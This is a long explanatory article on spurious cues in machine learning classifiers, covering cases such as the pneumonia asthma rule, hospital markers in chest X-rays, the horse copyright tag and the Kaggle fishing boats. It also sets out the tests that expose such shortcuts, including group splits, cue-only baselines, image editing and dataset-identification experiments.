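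The asthma association is a valid cue for predicting deaths under usual care. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, calls the model good for health insurers but says it needs repair before anyone uses it to decide treatment. An insurer wants to know how many of its customers will die if hospitals keep treating patients as they do now. A doctor who uses the same predictions to decide whom to admit changes the care those predictions depend on.

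### Why the researchers rejected the neural network

The project's neural networks were its most accurate models, but the researchers considered them too risky for patients and used logistic regression instead. On one dataset, Caruana and colleagues report an AUC of 0.86 for the neural network and 0.77 for logistic regression. AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

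These figures match the 2005 study, but its other results make the gap between the network and logistic regression look less impressive. Logistic regression scored 0.774 after training on 1,601 patients but 0.828 after training on 1,200 of them, which suggests that something went wrong in the larger run. The rule learner scored 0.851, too close to the network's 0.863 for the test to distinguish them. On the 14,199 inpatients, according to Caruana and colleagues, the network beat logistic regression by only about 0.02. The researchers gave up some accuracy by rejecting the network, but probably not much.

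The researchers could have corrected the asthma problem, for example by removing the asthma variable or retraining the network without patients with asthma. They rejected the network anyway because they worried that it might have learned similar patterns that nobody knew about. Caruana and colleagues give the hypothetical example of pregnant women, who might also receive aggressive treatment and so appear to be at low risk. The logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern too, but as a single negative weight that a person could see and change.

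Choosing the new weight for asthma is harder. Setting it to zero would treat asthma as irrelevant and still understate the danger if asthma raises the risk at home. A positive weight would be better, but its size would have to be based on medical judgement, because the inpatient records contain no information about patients with asthma who stayed at home.

The newer model of 2015 was an attempt to get high accuracy without losing the ability to inspect the result. It gives each variable its own curve, plus a few terms for pairs of variables, and adds them up:

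log(p / (1 − p)) = b + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here p is the probability of death, b is a baseline, and each f can be drawn as a graph. If the term for asthma were −0.5, for example, it would lower a 10% risk to about 6%. The model's AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression.

Its graphs showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, and Caruana and colleagues suspect that earlier or more aggressive care explains these patterns too. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a conference abstract from the American Association for the Advancement of Science, adds heart disease and suggests that the old neural network had learned the patterns for chest pain and heart disease, although the rule learner had not. If so, reading the rules in the 1990s uncovered one problem and missed at least two,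 which supports the decision not to trust the network.

The graphs also reflected how staff had filled in the records. A zero in the database could mean either a normal result or a missing one, and 91% of the patients had a recorded heart rate of zero. Patients with a zero for blood urea nitrogen, a test that can indicate kidney damage, had a lower predicted risk. Caruana and colleagues take this to mean that doctors seldom ordered the test for people who looked healthy, but normal results could also have produced the pattern.

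### Recognising the hospital from the X-ray

A neural network can use cues in chest X-rays that have nothing to do with the patient's health or treatment. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained neural networks to detect signs of pneumonia in 158,323 X-rays: 112,120 from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from a network of hospitals in Indiana. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the X-rays were labelled as showing pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana.

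The table gives the AUC of each network on X-rays that it had not seen in training.

| Training images | NIH test | Mount Sinai test | NIH and Mount Sinai together | Indiana test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network scored 0.931 on the NIH and Mount Sinai images combined, but only 0.733 on the NIH images alone and 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone. It did better on the combined set because it could tell which hospital an image came from, and the hospital was a strong clue to the label.

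A classifier could score well on the combined test by using only the hospital each X-ray came from. The AUC measures how often a classifier ranks an X-ray with pneumonia above one without. Given the hospitals' overall rates of pneumonia, about 73% of such pairs have the pneumonia case from Mount Sinai and the other from the NIH. In about 25%, both come from the same hospital, and in 2% the hospitals are reversed. A classifier that uses only the hospital ranks the 73% correctly, the 2% incorrectly and half of the rest correctly by chance, for an AUC of about 0.86. Zech and colleagues tested such a baseline, without using the X-rays, and got 0.861.

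They also trained a network to identify where each image came from. It was right for 99.95% of the NIH images, 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai and 95.6% of those from Indiana. Technicians place a metal token in the corner of the image to mark the patient's left or right side, and the tokens differed between hospitals. Covering the tokens would not have hidden an image's source, because when the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of about 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

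The best evidence that the networks used this information to predict pneumonia comes from an experiment by Zech and colleagues. They assembled sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from the NIH, with pneumonia in 5% of the patients overall. When both hospitals had the same rate, the network scored 0.739 on new images from those hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When they changed only the balance between the hospitals, raising the rate to 9.9% at Mount Sinai and cutting it to 0.1% at the NIH, the score on new images from the two hospitals rose to 0.899 and the score on images from Indiana fell to 0.641.

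The fall from 0.931 to 0.815 in the main comparison is less serious than it looks. The higher figure was inflated, and 0.815 is the best of the three results for Indiana, so training on both hospitals may well have helped. Indiana also had only 39 cases of pneumonia, so its result has a margin of error of about 0.07 either way. Some of the difference in pneumonia rates came from the labels, because the program that labelled Mount Sinai's images counted a case as positive even when the radiologist mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

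Using images from a single hospital does not necessarily solve the problem. Another network correctly identified whether each of 6,254 portable X-rays in a Mount Sinai test set came from the wards or the emergency department. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%).

### COVID-19 and cues from treatment

Source and label can be completely confounded when researchers take all their positive images from one collection and all their negative ones from another. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) studied COVID-19 detectors trained on such data. The detectors did much worse on X-rays from other hospitals, and the researchers traced part of the detectors' apparent success to features such as text markers on the images.

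A more recent study found a similar loss within one institution. *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024) reports that a COVID-19 classifier scored an AUC of 0.76 on X-rays from the collection used to train it, which ended in February 2021. It scored 0.67 on a second collection from the same institution, which continued until January 2022. The study does not establish the cause of the drop, which could be a spurious cue in the first collection or changes in the patients or the virus.

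Testing at other hospitals can reveal cues such as metal tokens, but not cues that are the same everywhere. Zech and colleagues give the example of pneumothorax, or air around the lung, which doctors often treat by inserting a chest tube. Many X-rays labelled as pneumothorax therefore show a tube, which is easier to detect than the air. A network that relied on tubes could score well at any hospital where doctors use them to treat the condition. In an emergency department, it could miss the patients who most needed a diagnosis, because they had not yet been treated and had no tube.

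## Photographs classified by background, bubbles and captions

Chest tubes and metal tokens appear in X-rays as a result of routine hospital work. Researchers who take their own photographs can create a spurious cue through the order in which they work. Thomas Dietterich, a machine learning researcher at Oregon State University, describes such a case in a statement that Branwen quotes in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*.

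### Bubbles around the insects

Dietterich's project aimed to recognise 54 classes of insects. The specimens were in vials, stored in boxes sorted by class. He hired students to photograph them, and they naturally worked through one box, and therefore one class, at a time. Bubbles formed in the alcohol around the insects and differed from day to day. The classifier did surprisingly well, but a saliency map, which shows which pixels influenced its decision, revealed that it was using the bubbles instead of the insects.

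To illustrate how much bubbles could contribute, suppose the students photographed three classes a day for 18 days. A classifier that guessed at random would be right once in 54 attempts, or 1.9% of the time. One that used only the bubbles to identify the day could narrow the choice to three classes and be right a third of the time. If the bubbles also differed between boxes on the same day, it could do better.

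Dietterich's group undertook the project because counts of insects and other arthropods are valuable ecological data, but identifying the specimens takes a long time and requires scarce expertise (Oregon State University slides, 2011). Oregon State University's *Insect Identification for Environmental Monitoring and Ecological Science* describes the equipment the group used for nine kinds of stonefly. An operator dropped each specimen into a well of alcohol, and a pump pushed it along a tube to a microscope, where a jet of liquid turned it to show different sides. The 54 classes may have belonged to a different set of photographs.

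Dietterich's account is first-hand, and he had little reason to invent a mistake that embarrassed him. But he gives no date or accuracy figure and does not say whether anyone photographed the insects again to confirm the fault. He mentions no use of the classifier outside the laboratory, so the case shows wasted work but no harm to an ecological survey. He already knew the tank story and calls his error "the oldest mistake in the book (even if it was apocryphal)". He advises randomising the order of the photographs.

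### How a saliency map assigns credit

In *Analyzing Classifiers*, Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015) compared two classifiers of everyday photographs using layer-wise relevance propagation, which produces a saliency map by dividing a classifier's score among the pixels. Some other saliency maps show how much the score would change if each pixel changed slightly.

The method starts with the score for a class, such as "horse", and works backwards through the classifier. Each unit passes its share of the credit to the units that fed it, in proportion to what they contributed:

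Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) Rⱼ

Here zᵢⱼ is the contribution of unit i to unit j in the next layer, zⱼ is the total that unit j receives, and Rⱼ is the credit that unit j passes back. In practice, researchers adjust the formula to avoid dividing by totals close to zero.

Suppose a photograph contains a caption and the outline of a horse, and a small network has two intermediate units. The first unit receives 3 from the caption and 1 from the outline, and the second receives only 1, from the outline. The output is their sum, 4 + 1 = 5. Working backwards, the first unit passes 3 to the caption and 1 to the outline, and the second passes 1 to the outline. The caption therefore gets 3 of the score of 5 and the outline gets 2, so the caption would be brighter on the map.

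Such a map can still mislead. For example, a unit might output 1 if it finds a caption, an outline or both. When both are present, the formula credits each with half of the output, but removing either one leaves the output at 1. A map therefore helps to find a suspected cue, but testing it requires changing the cue and seeing whether the answer changes.

Bach and colleagues checked their maps in a similar way. They replaced parts of the image with random values, and the score fell faster when they started with the parts ranked highest in the map than when they chose parts in random order.

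### The tag on the horse photographs

The photographs came from PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 images that researchers used to compare classifiers on 20 kinds of object. The older of the two classifiers used Fisher vectors, which summarise local patterns of light and dark in a picture. The newer one was a deep neural network.

On one photograph of a horse, the neural network's map highlighted the animal, while the Fisher vector classifier's map highlighted the bottom left corner, where the researchers found a small copyright tag giving the picture's source. A later study by much the same group, *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019), found similar tags at the bottom or bottom left of about a fifth of the horse photographs.

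They then removed the tag from a horse photograph. The Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the neural network's output hardly changed. They also put a sports car on a green meadow. The Fisher vector classifier correctly detected no horse, but detected one when they added the tag. These edits are better evidence than the maps alone, because only the tag differed in each comparison.

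The design of the older classifier made such a cue easy to use. It kept a separate set of features for the whole picture, each of three strips and each of four quarters, so it could give a large weight to lettering in the bottom left quarter and none to lettering elsewhere. The tag stayed in roughly the same place while the rest of the picture varied, as did the notes in the corner of the chorale pages.

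Test scores did not reveal the reliance on spurious cues. Bach and colleagues report average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks pictures of an object above other pictures. To calculate it for horses, one goes down the ranking, records the share of pictures so far that show horses each time a horse appears, and averages those shares. A perfect ranking scores 100%.

| Class | Fisher vectors | Neural network |
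|---|---|---|
| Horse | 80.45% | 81.60% |
| Boat | 70.88% | 77.20% |
| Sheep | 49.58% | 74.04% |
| Average of all 20 classes | 59.99% | 72.12% |

The two classifiers were practically equal on horses, although the older one was much worse on average. But the tag cannot account for all of the older classifier's success with horses. Suppose 50 of 1,000 test pictures show horses, and the tag appears on ten of those and on no other pictures. A classifier that ranked the ten tagged pictures first and the rest at random would have an average precision of a little over 25%. Measuring how much of the 80.45% depended on the tag would require removing the tag from every test picture and scoring the classifier again.

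Lapuschkin and colleagues looked for the other cues with a program that made a map for each horse picture and grouped the maps by similarity, so that a person could inspect a few groups instead of every map. The program found four groups for the Fisher vector classifier. The classifier relied on a horse and rider in one group, on hurdles and other show-jumping surroundings in another, and on the tag in the last two, one of upright pictures and the other of wide ones.

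Lapuschkin and colleagues conclude that the classifier would probably fail to detect horses in the real world. That seems too strong, since most of the horse pictures had no tag and one group of maps centred on the animals. The classifier would probably do worse on horses in a field without hurdles or riders. Nobody is known to have used it for anything that mattered, and neither study reports harm. The tag presumably came from whoever published the photographs. The people who compiled the collection overlooked it, and so did its users for almost a decade.

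### Water, sky and padding

The older classifier also relied on surroundings with a real connection to the object. It identified boats mainly by the water. Given a photograph of a shipwreck on land, it treated the image as evidence against a boat and labelled it "aeroplane". The neural network still treated the outline of the wreck as evidence for a boat.

Bach and colleagues measured this dependence for every class, using boxes people had drawn around the objects. They divided the average credit per pixel outside the box by the average inside it, counting only pixels with positive credit. For the Fisher vector classifier, the ratio was especially high for boats and aeroplanes. A high ratio alone doesn't show that a cue is spurious, because the area outside the box can include water, which will often help to find boats in new photographs, or a copyright tag, which will help only with pictures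 from the same source.

The neural network had an advantage because it had already learned from ImageNet, a much larger and more varied collection that includes zebras and sorrel horses, before the researchers adapted it to PASCAL VOC. The Fisher vector classifier learned only from PASCAL VOC. The results therefore do not show that neural networks in general avoid such cues, and this network relied on a different spurious cue.

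The network accepted only square pictures. To make a wide photograph square, the researchers repeated the pixels along its border to fill the empty space. Most aeroplane pictures had blue sky at the border, so the filling was smooth and blue, and the network learned to treat it as evidence of an aeroplane. When Lapuschkin and colleagues filled the space differently, the network's output changed considerably.

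The researchers had introduced this artefact themselves while preparing the data. They had looked through maps for all 20 classes without noticing it, and found it only when their program sorted the aeroplane maps into groups. They may have missed it partly because aeroplanes are often in the sky, so a map highlighting blue at the edge of the picture looks reasonable. The highlighted corner of a horse picture was much easier to recognise as a mistake. Neither the classifier nor the padding is known to have caused harm outside the experiment.

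### Rulers and ink on skin

In photographs of skin, it can be hard to decide whether a cue is a fault. Andre Esteva and colleagues trained a neural network to recognise skin cancer. According to a press account that Branwen quotes, the network was more likely to call a growth malignant if the picture contained a ruler. Dermatologists tend to measure the growths that worry them, so they had created the artefact in the course of their work. The account leaves out how the researchers discovered the artefact.

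Doctors sometimes mark suspicious growths with purple ink. Julia Winkler and colleagues compared photographs of growths with and without these marks and found that the ink raised the probability of cancer that a commercial classifier assigned.

Branwen objects that this does not prove the classifier would do worse in practice, because the ink is a sign that a doctor was concerned, and a classifier may be right to take that into account. He is right that a changed answer does not by itself show harm to patients, and he suggests testing the system in several hospitals and following up the patients. But the ink, like a chest tube in an X-ray, appears only after a doctor has acted, so it would be missing when people photograph their own skin to decide whether to see a doctor.

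### The wolf and husky classifier was bad on purpose

The best-known example from this period is a classifier that separated wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Ribeiro and colleagues (2016) deliberately built it that way for *Why Should I Trust You?*, to find out whether people would notice the fault. People often describe it as an accident, and even Lapuschkin and colleagues list it beside their own discoveries without mentioning that it was deliberate.

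"Why Should I Trust You?" (2016) describes a classifier trained to tell wolves from huskies using 20 hand-picked photographs, in which every wolf was in snow and no husky was. The researchers used the first pooling layer of an existing neural network to describe the photographs, and trained a logistic regression on the descriptions. Early layers mostly register edges, colours and other simple properties, which must have made snow easier to learn than the differences between two very similar animals. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" when there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise.

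The subjects were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one course in machine learning. They saw ten of the classifier's answers, of which eight were right. In the other two, it had labelled a husky in snow a wolf and a wolf without snow a husky. The researchers asked whether the students would trust the classifier in the real world, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then showed the students the same ten pictures with explanations and repeated the questions.

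The explanations came from LIME, a method that hides different parts of a picture, records how the classifier's output changes, and fits a weighted sum to the results. The parts with the largest weights form the explanation, and for the misclassified husky these were patches of snow. Three evaluators read the students' answers and decided by majority vote whether each mentioned the snow or the background.

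| | Before the explanations | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

At least 13 students therefore noticed the cue only the second time. Some might have noticed it without the explanations, just because the researchers had asked the same questions again, and the study had no comparison group to rule this out. The test was also fairly easy, since both misclassified photographs broke the usual pattern of snow and the snow covered a visible part of the picture. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was small. Nobody deployed the classifier, so it could not have caused harm, and it does not show how often such faults arise by accident.

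The same researchers also studied an unplanned fault in a text classifier, which they had trained to separate newsgroup messages about Christianity from messages about atheism. It classified 94.0% of the test messages correctly, but only 57.3% of pages from religious and atheist websites. The messages contained names and header lines that helped to predict the newsgroup but would be useless elsewhere. When the researchers removed many of these features and retrained the classifier, its accuracy fell to 88.6% on the messages but rose to 69.0% on the websites. Websites differ from newsgroups in many other ways, which may explain why even the improved classifier did much worse on them.

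### Fishing boats that predicted the catch

In 2017, a similar fault appeared in a contest on the website Kaggle, where far more people saw it. The Nature Conservancy, an environmental organisation, wanted programs that could detect and identify fish in video recorded on fishing vessels, to help manage fish stocks. Contestants had to assign each image to one of eight classes, mostly species of fish.

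Gidi Shperber (2017), in *What I’ve learned from Kaggle’s fisheries competition*, recalls that an existing neural network adapted to the training images reached about 99% accuracy when contestants set aside random images for testing. When he and his partner instead set aside all the images from one boat, accuracy fell almost to chance. Another contestant reports in *Feedback on the nc-fish Kaggle competition* (2017) that his network tended to learn the boat more than the fish because the training images came from only a few boats.

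The cameras were fixed in place, so each boat had its own recognisable background, and different boats caught different fish. The cameras also produced many nearly identical images, which a random split would divide between training and testing. Shperber's test removed both the familiar boats and the near-duplicates, along with the familiar lighting and camera angle, so it does not show how much of the 99% came from recognising boats and how much from remembering particular scenes. Painting out the fish and checking whether the network still predicted the species would have isolated the effect of the background.

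A contestant had warned of the problem while the contest was still running. Writing in the forum thread *Kaggle 'The Nature Conservancy Fisheries Monitoring' competition*, he told others that with the usual methods "you predict the ships and not the fish". When he set aside one ship, his log loss rose to between 3 and 4. Log loss measures how much probability a program gives to the correct answers:

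log loss = −(1/N) Σ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability given to the correct class of image i, and N is the number of images. Giving all eight classes equal probability produces a loss of log 8, or about 2.1. A loss of 3 or 4 is therefore worse than admitting complete ignorance, which means that the program was often confident and wrong.

The organisers' final test confirmed the warning. The first ranking used 1,000 images, largely from familiar boats, and Shperber remembers a leading score of about 0.2. The final ranking used about 12,000 more images, including new boats, and the best score worsened to 1.06. A sample entry the organisers had supplied at the start of the contest came 30th. The contestant who had complained that his network was learning the boats fell from about 150th of 2,293 in the first ranking to 321st of 391 in the final one.

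According to Shperber, the cameras were meant to ensure that crews were catching permitted fish, such as tuna, and not protected animals. A program that relied on the boat would have been especially unsuitable for this, because if a tuna boat caught a shark, the program would probably have reported tuna.

The final test exposed the fault before anyone relied on the programs, so none of these accounts describes such a failure at sea. The AI Incident Database nevertheless includes Shperber's post, under a title about discouraged competitors. Only around 300 of some 2,300 contestants submitted an entry in the second stage, and Shperber thinks many gave up because they compared their results with scores that other programs had achieved by recognising boats.

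## Why held-out tests miss spurious cues, and which tests find them

The fisheries contestants' accuracy was about 99% when they held out images at random, but fell almost to chance when they held out every image from one boat. A random split leaves cues such as the boats' backgrounds in both the training and test sets.

### Two hundred photographs

Suppose researchers take 100 photographs of tanks under cloud and 100 of empty woods in sunshine, and train a classifier on a random half of each set. The 100 held-out photographs follow the same pattern, so a classifier that uses only the weather gets them all right. The researchers then test it on 50 new photographs of tanks and 50 of empty woods, with half of each set taken under cloud. The classifier labels every cloudy picture a tank and every sunny one empty woods, so it gets 25 of each set right and scores 50%.

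A classifier that uses only the spurious cue is right as often as the cue and the label agree. A random split leaves this rate about the same in both parts, so holding out 10,000 pictures instead of 100 would only measure it more precisely. A classifier that detected tanks would also score 100% on the held-out pictures, so no score on this collection could tell the two classifiers apart, however the researchers divided it.

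Suppose instead that the weather matched the label in only 90% of the pictures, with ten of the tank pictures taken in sunshine and ten of the empty woods under cloud. About half of these exceptions will be in the held-out set. The table compares a classifier that uses only the weather with one that recognises tanks correctly 90% of the time in any weather.

| Held-out pictures | Number | Right, from weather alone | Right, from tanks |
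|---|---|---|---|
| Weather and label agree | 90 | 90 | 81 |
| Weather and label disagree | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| All | 100 | 90 | 90 |

The classifiers have identical overall scores, but their scores on the ten exceptions are completely different. A tank detector that was right 90% of the time would get all ten wrong about once in ten billion tests. Even two exceptions would be informative, since the detector would get both wrong only once in a hundred tests. But somebody has to know which pictures are the exceptions and score them separately.

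The exceptions also matter in training. If the weather always matches the label, a perceptron that classifies by weather makes no errors, so its weights stop changing. With ten exceptions among the training pictures, it keeps making errors, and the corrections push it towards features of the tanks. A large enough classifier can instead memorise those ten pictures and keep using the weather for the rest, but it would then fail on the held-out exceptions.

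If the tanks are hard to see, the wrong classifier can have the higher held-out accuracy. Suppose the best available tank feature is right 80% of the time in any weather, and the weather agrees with the label 90% of the time. When the two disagree, the weather is right more often, so a classifier gets its best held-out score by following the weather. It scores 90%, while one that uses the tank feature scores 80%. Where weather and label are unrelated, the weather classifier scores 50% and the tank classifier still scores 80%.

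In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) varied how often a cue agreed with the class in ImageNet, a real collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. Their cue was JPEG compression, which makes image files smaller by discarding fine detail. They defined 22 compression settings, assigned one at random to each class, applied it to a chosen share of that class's training images, and gave the other images random settings. As that share rose, a neural network did better on test images compressed according to the same scheme and worse on the original test images. Only strong links did noticeable harm. The network learned to rely on the settings even though each was assigned to about 45 classes and so could only narrow the choice.

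### The cases compared

The table leaves out Philco's tank detector, for which nobody has shown any fault.

| Case | Source of the cue | Confirmed? | How people found it | Test that would have caught it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bach chorales | Notes in one corner of the page | Cue present, by Minsky's account; its use not shown | Minsky looked at the pages | Covering or swapping the corners |
| Tank photographs | Weather or film development | No | Differs between tellings | New photographs of both classes in the same conditions |
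| Hand-printed characters | None identified | No | Critics tried the method on fifty writers and it did badly | Testing on new writers, to measure the loss |
| Ballroom dances | Tempo | Yes | Sturm changed the speed of the recordings | Tempo-only baseline, then changing the speed |
| Music genres | Artists and inaudible sound | Partly | Researchers identified the recordings and filtered the sound | Splitting by artist; removing the sound before training |
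| Pneumonia deaths | Care given to patients with asthma | Pattern yes; explanation only likely | Researchers read the rules | None on inpatient records alone |
| Chest X-rays | Pneumonia rates that differed between hospitals | Yes | Researchers tested at another hospital and varied the rates | Hospital-only baseline |
| Insects | Bubbles in the alcohol | By a saliency map only | Saliency map | Photographing the specimens again on other days |
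| Horses | Copyright tag | Yes | Saliency map, then editing | Removing the tag from every test picture |
| Aeroplanes | Padding at the border | Yes | A program that grouped saliency maps | Padding the pictures differently |
| Wolves and huskies | Snow | Yes, and deliberate | Known from the start | Huskies in snow and wolves without it |
| Fishing boats | Each boat's background | Largely; scores collapsed on unfamiliar boats | Contestants set aside a boat | Splitting by boat |

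People found the fishing and X-ray faults largely through test scores. In most of the other confirmed cases, somebody worked out what to test only after looking at the data, a list of rules or a saliency map.

The asthma rule would probably have passed even an external test, at any hospital that gave patients with asthma the same care.

### Random order and matched conditions

A cue is easiest to deal with before anyone takes a photograph. After the bubbles, Dietterich advised randomising the order. If researchers photograph 100 scenes a day for two days, and put tanks in a random half of the 200, the first day will usually have between 43 and 57 tank pictures. A classifier that used only the day would seldom be right more than 57% of the time. The same limit applies to film, light and anything else that changed between the days, and the great advantage of randomising is that this includes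 things nobody thought of.

Tanks are harder to shuffle than vials of insects. If a crew can move the tanks only once, choosing the day by coin toss doesn't help, because all the tank pictures will still come from one day. It would be better to take the pictures over twelve half-day sessions, with tanks present in six chosen at random. Every picture from a session would still have the same label, so a classifier could score perfectly on a random split of the pictures by recognising the session. The researchers would therefore have to hold out whole sessions for testing.

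Random order also can't remove a cue that comes with the class itself, such as the tracks left by tanks or the wakes of ships. And no one can randomise pictures that strangers have already taken and put on the web.

Matching is an alternative when people know which condition they are worried about, though it doesn't protect against conditions they didn't think to match. They can photograph each scene with and without a tank in the same light, or cut both kinds of sample from one frame of aerial film. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) photographed 730 objects and scenes twice from the same angle, once with a modern smartphone and once with an older digital camera. Any consistent difference within the pairs must come from the equipment or its settings, because the subject is the same.

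Pictures without the object need to be chosen as carefully as pictures with it. In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (2011), the computer vision researchers Torralba and Efros trained a car detector on each of six collections. They tested each detector on cars from its own collection, first against background examples from that collection and then against background examples from all six. For three of the collections, average precision fell by 16% to 20%, apparently because the new backgrounds contained things the detectors misclassified as cars. The ImageNet detector, trained on more varied backgrounds, did not get worse.

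Torralba and Efros also asked how anyone could be sure that a boat classifier was relying on the boat and not the water. They suggested training it on many pictures of rivers, lakes and seas without boats. Such pictures are exceptions like those in the tank example, but collected on purpose. Four years later, Bach and colleagues reported a classifier that identified boats mainly by the water.

### Splitting by site or day

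Researchers can test for spurious cues in existing data by setting aside every picture from one boat, hospital, writer or day, so that the test pictures do not share that group's peculiarities with the training pictures. If the score falls sharply, the classifier probably depended on something specific to the groups. The fall doesn't show what that was, and some of it may occur because the subjects are unfamiliar or because the test set no longer contains near-duplicates of training pictures.

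When a test holds out whole groups, the choice of group determines which cues it can reveal. Medical researchers commonly split by patient, which prevents a classifier from scoring well by recognising patients it was trained on. This split doesn't reveal whether the classifier relies on cues from the scanner or the hospital, because other patients from the same hospital remain in the training set. Splitting by hospital won't reveal a cue that every hospital shares, such as chest tubes.

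Splitting by group also requires each class to appear in several groups. Dietterich's students photographed one class of insect at a time, so holding out a session could remove a whole class from training. In the standard tank story, holding out the cloudy day would remove every tank from the training data. When a condition and a label are completely confounded, no split of the data can separate them, and the researchers have to collect more data.

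### Cue-only baselines and editing

A cue-only baseline measures how well a classifier could score using only a suspected cue. For tank photographs, the baseline might be a rule that uses only average brightness. If the rule does no better than guessing, brightness alone cannot explain a high score, though it might help in combination with something else. If the rule does as well as the full classifier, the classifier's score is not evidence that it recognises tanks.

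The results between these extremes can be informative too. Let A be the classifier's accuracy and b the accuracy of the cue-only rule on the same pictures. Even if the classifier is right every time the cue is right, it must also be right in at least

(A − b) / (1 − b)

of the pictures in which the cue is wrong. A classifier that scores 97% when weather alone scores 90% must therefore get at least seven in ten of the exceptions right, so it has learned something besides the weather. But a high baseline does not prove that the classifier uses the cue. A perfect tank detector would still be perfect if the weather happened to match the labels.

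Editing the cue, as researchers did with the horse tag, tests whether a classifier uses it. This works only for a cue somebody already suspects, and a few edited pictures do not show how much of the overall accuracy depends on it. A clumsy edit can also cause errors unrelated to the cue, as the filter on the genre recordings may have done.

The same kind of editing can also remedy the problem during training. Stojnić and colleagues randomly changed the colours of training images, blurred them and turned some grey. The resulting network was much less sensitive to how a photograph had been taken and processed. Such changes are safe only when they don't change which class an image belongs to. Random colour changes, for example, would be a poor choice for a classifier that has to tell ripe tomatoes from unripe ones.

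### External tests

An external test is closest to actual use because it changes many conditions at once. Torralba and Efros trained classifiers to find pictures containing cars and tested each on all six collections. Average precision was 53.4% when the training and test pictures came from the same collection and 27.5% when they came from different ones.

A drop like this has several possible causes. The collections differed in what a typical car looked like, and Torralba and Efros point out that no reasonable algorithm trained only on rear views of racing cars would recognise a family saloon from the side. People may also have applied labels differently. These differences would lower the score just as reliance on the copyright tag would, but they are not spurious cues in that sense.

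Some collections are also easier than others, so a higher score on another collection does not mean that a classifier works better on unfamiliar data. A classifier trained to find people in PASCAL VOC pictures scored 20.7% on its own collection and averaged 27.1% on the other five. Comparing classifiers on the same test is fairer. On ImageNet's car pictures, the classifier trained on ImageNet scored 57.4%, while those trained on other collections averaged 29.4%. On PASCAL's car pictures, however, the ImageNet classifier scored 36.0%, slightly ahead of PASCAL's own at 35.2%.

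A model can also pass an external test for the wrong reason if the new collection contains the same cue. For example, new tank photographs would not reveal that a model relied on the weather if the army had again driven its tanks out only on cloudy days.

### Naming the dataset

If each collection has its own recognisable character, a classifier should be able to tell which one a picture came from. Torralba and Efros tested this with twelve collections, in a game they called "Name That Dataset". They trained a simple classifier on 1,000 pictures from each collection and tested it on 300 others from each. It was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% for random guessing.

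Much of this was unsurprising, because some collections specialised in street scenes and others in single objects. Torralba and Efros therefore repeated the test using only cars cut out of pictures from five collections. The classifier identified the right collection 61% of the time, against 20% for guessing. The cars differed between collections. One collection showed them mostly from the side, for example, and another had a lot of racing cars.

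Researchers responded over the next decade by building much larger and more varied collections. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the game with three of these: YFCC, whose photographs come from Flickr, and CC and DataComp, which come from the wider web. They trained a neural network on a million images from each collection and tested it on 10,000 others from each. It identified the right collection 84.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

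Twenty researchers each classified 100 images and averaged 45.4% accuracy, even though they could browse the labelled training images for as long as they liked. A tiny network with about 7,000 weights reached 72.4%.

As a control, Liu and He drew three sets of images at random from YFCC alone and trained a network to tell them apart. With small sets, the network memorised every training image but classified only a third of new images correctly, as expected by chance. The high scores on the real collections therefore came from differences that recur in new images, not from memorisation.

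### Content or traces of processing?

Identifying those differences is harder. Liu and He suspected low-level traces such as those left by JPEG compression, so they trained and tested networks on images they had blurred, recoloured, shrunk or covered with noise. Accuracy was still between 75% and 81% on most versions, and they concluded that the networks used more than low-level traces.

In *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024) went further by removing most of each image and training a new classifier on what was left. In effect, they built a series of cue-only baselines for the same three collections.

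| What the classifier received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full images | 82.0% |
| Images compressed into a short code and rebuilt by a neural network | 77.4% |
| Outlines of objects | 73.2% |
| A one-sentence caption written by an AI model | 63.8% |
| The image's pixels in random order | 52.2% |
| The image's average colour | 48.5% |

The average colour worked partly because YFCC's pictures were much darker than the others. A perceptron that measured total light, as in Minsky's version of the tank story, could have used that difference.

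Zeng and colleagues conclude that the collections differ mainly in content. Their best evidence comes from the captions, because a classifier given only a caption cannot directly detect compression or image size, although the caption may mention that a picture is blurred or is a drawing. But each baseline shows only that some information was available. A network given the full images might have used an easier cue instead of the content.

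Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, argue that the network used an easier cue, the original size of the images. Networks of this kind usually receive every picture at the same size, such as 224 by 224 pixels. Shrinking a large photograph or stretching a small one to fit leaves faint traces. The three collections had different typical image sizes, so these traces could reveal which collection an image came from.

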